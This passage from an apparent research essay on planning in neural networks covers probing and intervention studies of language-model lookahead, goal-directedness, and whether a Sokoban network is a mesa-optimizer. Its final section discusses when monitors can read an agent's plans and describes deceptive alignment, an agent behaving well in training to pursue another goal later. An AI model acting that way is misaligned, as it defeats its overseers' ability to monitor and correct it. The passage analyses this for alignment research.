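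*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general test. A feature counts as planning if it points to a later word, and if suppressing it early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between and removes the later word. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B also produced a rhyme for the same first line, but no feature passed the test. Its features for "habit" affected the output only when it was about to write that word. On short programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model had written the comma that comes before the "1". Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

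Nainani and colleagues also compared this model with its version before instruction tuning, which also planned, but less effectively. In this case at least, the planning seems to have come mainly from training to predict text, and tuning refined it. This fits with earlier research, cited in *ParaScopes* (2025), in which tuning on human feedback changed how models represent future text.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied a similar definition to Qwen-3 models of different sizes. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" should already choose "an" over "a" because of that later word. They found that this ability grows with model size. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025)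 reports short planning horizons for text that follows a simple grammar and longer ones for finding paths.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the clearest case of a model having information that it doesn't use. Ma and Rui tested three families of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they went back to the rhyming word in the first line when producing the rhyme. Probing alone would have suggested that all three models had the same plan.

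All of these models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the results don't show how far ahead the best current models plan. The experiments also leave out models that reason in writing before they answer. These models can list and compare options in plain text, and the obvious intervention is to edit that text and see whether the answer changes.

### Is goal-directed behaviour just model-based learning?

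Some researchers in AI alignment care about planning because they want to know whether an agent will pursue goals. In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Adam Shimi asked whether planning and pursuing goals are the same thing. Shimi had noticed that a standard textbook compares model-based learning to what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, and model-free learning to habit. The comparison resembled an example by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in which one tic-tac-toe program searches through possible continuations and another looks up each move in a table. They play identically, but only the one that searches seems to be driven by a goal.

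Commenters disagreed. One pointed out that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned to play complex video games without a model, seem fairly goal-directed. The same commenter listed AlphaZero without its tree search, a weaker example because its network learned from that search. The commenter also described an agent that gets out of mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. It has no visible model, but it will still get out if the exit is moved to another part of the outer wall.

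The wall-following agent shows that an agent can pass some behavioural tests for planning without planning. It copes with changed transitions by responding to the walls as it meets them, much as Herbert did with soda cans. It would fail a test that required it to choose correctly at a fork before seeing what lay beyond.

Nor does building an agent to be model-based guarantee that its behavior will be goal-directed. Shimi asked about a model-based agent that doesn't update its model when the environment changes. The commenter agreed that this makes the agent less goal-directed, and thought that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Another commenter objected to inferring from an agent's intelligence that it must be model-based, since how well "agent" describes a system is a separate question from which concepts its programmers used. That objection seems right, and the inference contains the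 same mistake as the argument from training.

### Is the DRC a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer, regardless of its behaviour, if it is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. A *mesa-optimizer* is an optimizer produced by training, and its *mesa-objective* is the objective it uses to score options. The mesa-objective may differ from both the training reward and the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective an observer would infer from the system's actions.

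Taufeeque and colleagues say that the DRC settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They point to its planning process and to the activity in its path channels, which they regard as a learned value function. This activity does not reflect Sokoban's penalty of 0.1 per step, so they argue that the learned values leave out part of the training reward, but that the omission is harmless.

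The network fits the search part of the definition well, since it extends several possible paths and rejects some of them. It is doubtful whether it fits the part about an objective. In the edited level where the network chose a 13-step route over a 7-step one, the longer route would have added 0.6 in penalties, but this difference did not affect the competition between the routes.

One possible explanation is that the network has an objective without a step penalty, and its search happens to favour short routes. Its behavioural objective would then include path length but its mesa-objective would not, which is the kind of gap Hubinger and colleagues wanted to describe. Another is that the network has no objective that scores paths, only a procedure for joining boxes to targets.

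Breadth-first search explores outwards one step at a time and returns the first route that reaches the goal. This is the shortest route, although the algorithm never compares the lengths of two routes. Its only objective is a yes-or-no check for whether it has reached the goal, but it still counts as a search. The DRC has channels that mark the targets, and they seem to play a similar role. If a yes-or-no check counts as an explicitly represented objective, the DRC is a mesa-optimizer. But if the objective has to rank the alternatives, as the phrase "score high" suggests, Taufeeque and colleagues haven't shown that the DRC has one.

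The claim about the step penalty applies only to the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the network probably calculates its overall value estimate by counting the active squares in those channels. If so, path length affects its estimate of how well a level will go, but not its choice of route.

The DRC is therefore a good example of learned search, but whether it has a learned objective is debatable. Hubinger and colleagues might accept this uncertainty, since they wrote that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". They also doubted whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective, which was their main concern.

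### Which safety arguments need a used model

Some conclusions about safety follow from a recoverable model alone, and others need much more:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Somebody could extract the environment's dynamics from the agent and plan with them | A recoverable model |
| Choosing a model-free algorithm won't keep this information out of a sufficiently general agent | A recoverable model |
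| A monitor can read what the agent is about to do | A represented plan that the agent acts on |
| Editing the agent's model or plan will change its behaviour | A used model or plan |
| The agent will work out a new route to its goal if we block the old one | A used model that covers the new route |
| The agent behaves well in training in order to pursue another goal later | A used model of its own training |

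The first two matter for anyone who releases an agent, because other people could extract a model from it and use that model to train new policies, as Letcher and colleagues did with the simulated arm. They could do this even if the agent never used the information itself.

A monitor needs more than a probe that can read the agent's plan. If the agent works like Llama-3.1-70B at the line break, changing what the probe reads will have no effect. If it works like Leela on the puzzles Leela gets wrong, the monitor will predict a move that the agent doesn't make.

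The last conclusion in the table describes what Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. The agent would have to predict how its behaviour affects its training and choose accordingly. The theorem by Richens and colleagues can't establish that an agent does this, since it guarantees only that a model can be recovered.

But the absence of a model isn't reassuring in itself. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to go to red things instead of doors, and later walk past a blue door. A network with no model could learn the same mistake. If something blocked the way, an agent with only stored responses would probably get stuck, while one that planned would look for another route to the red thing.
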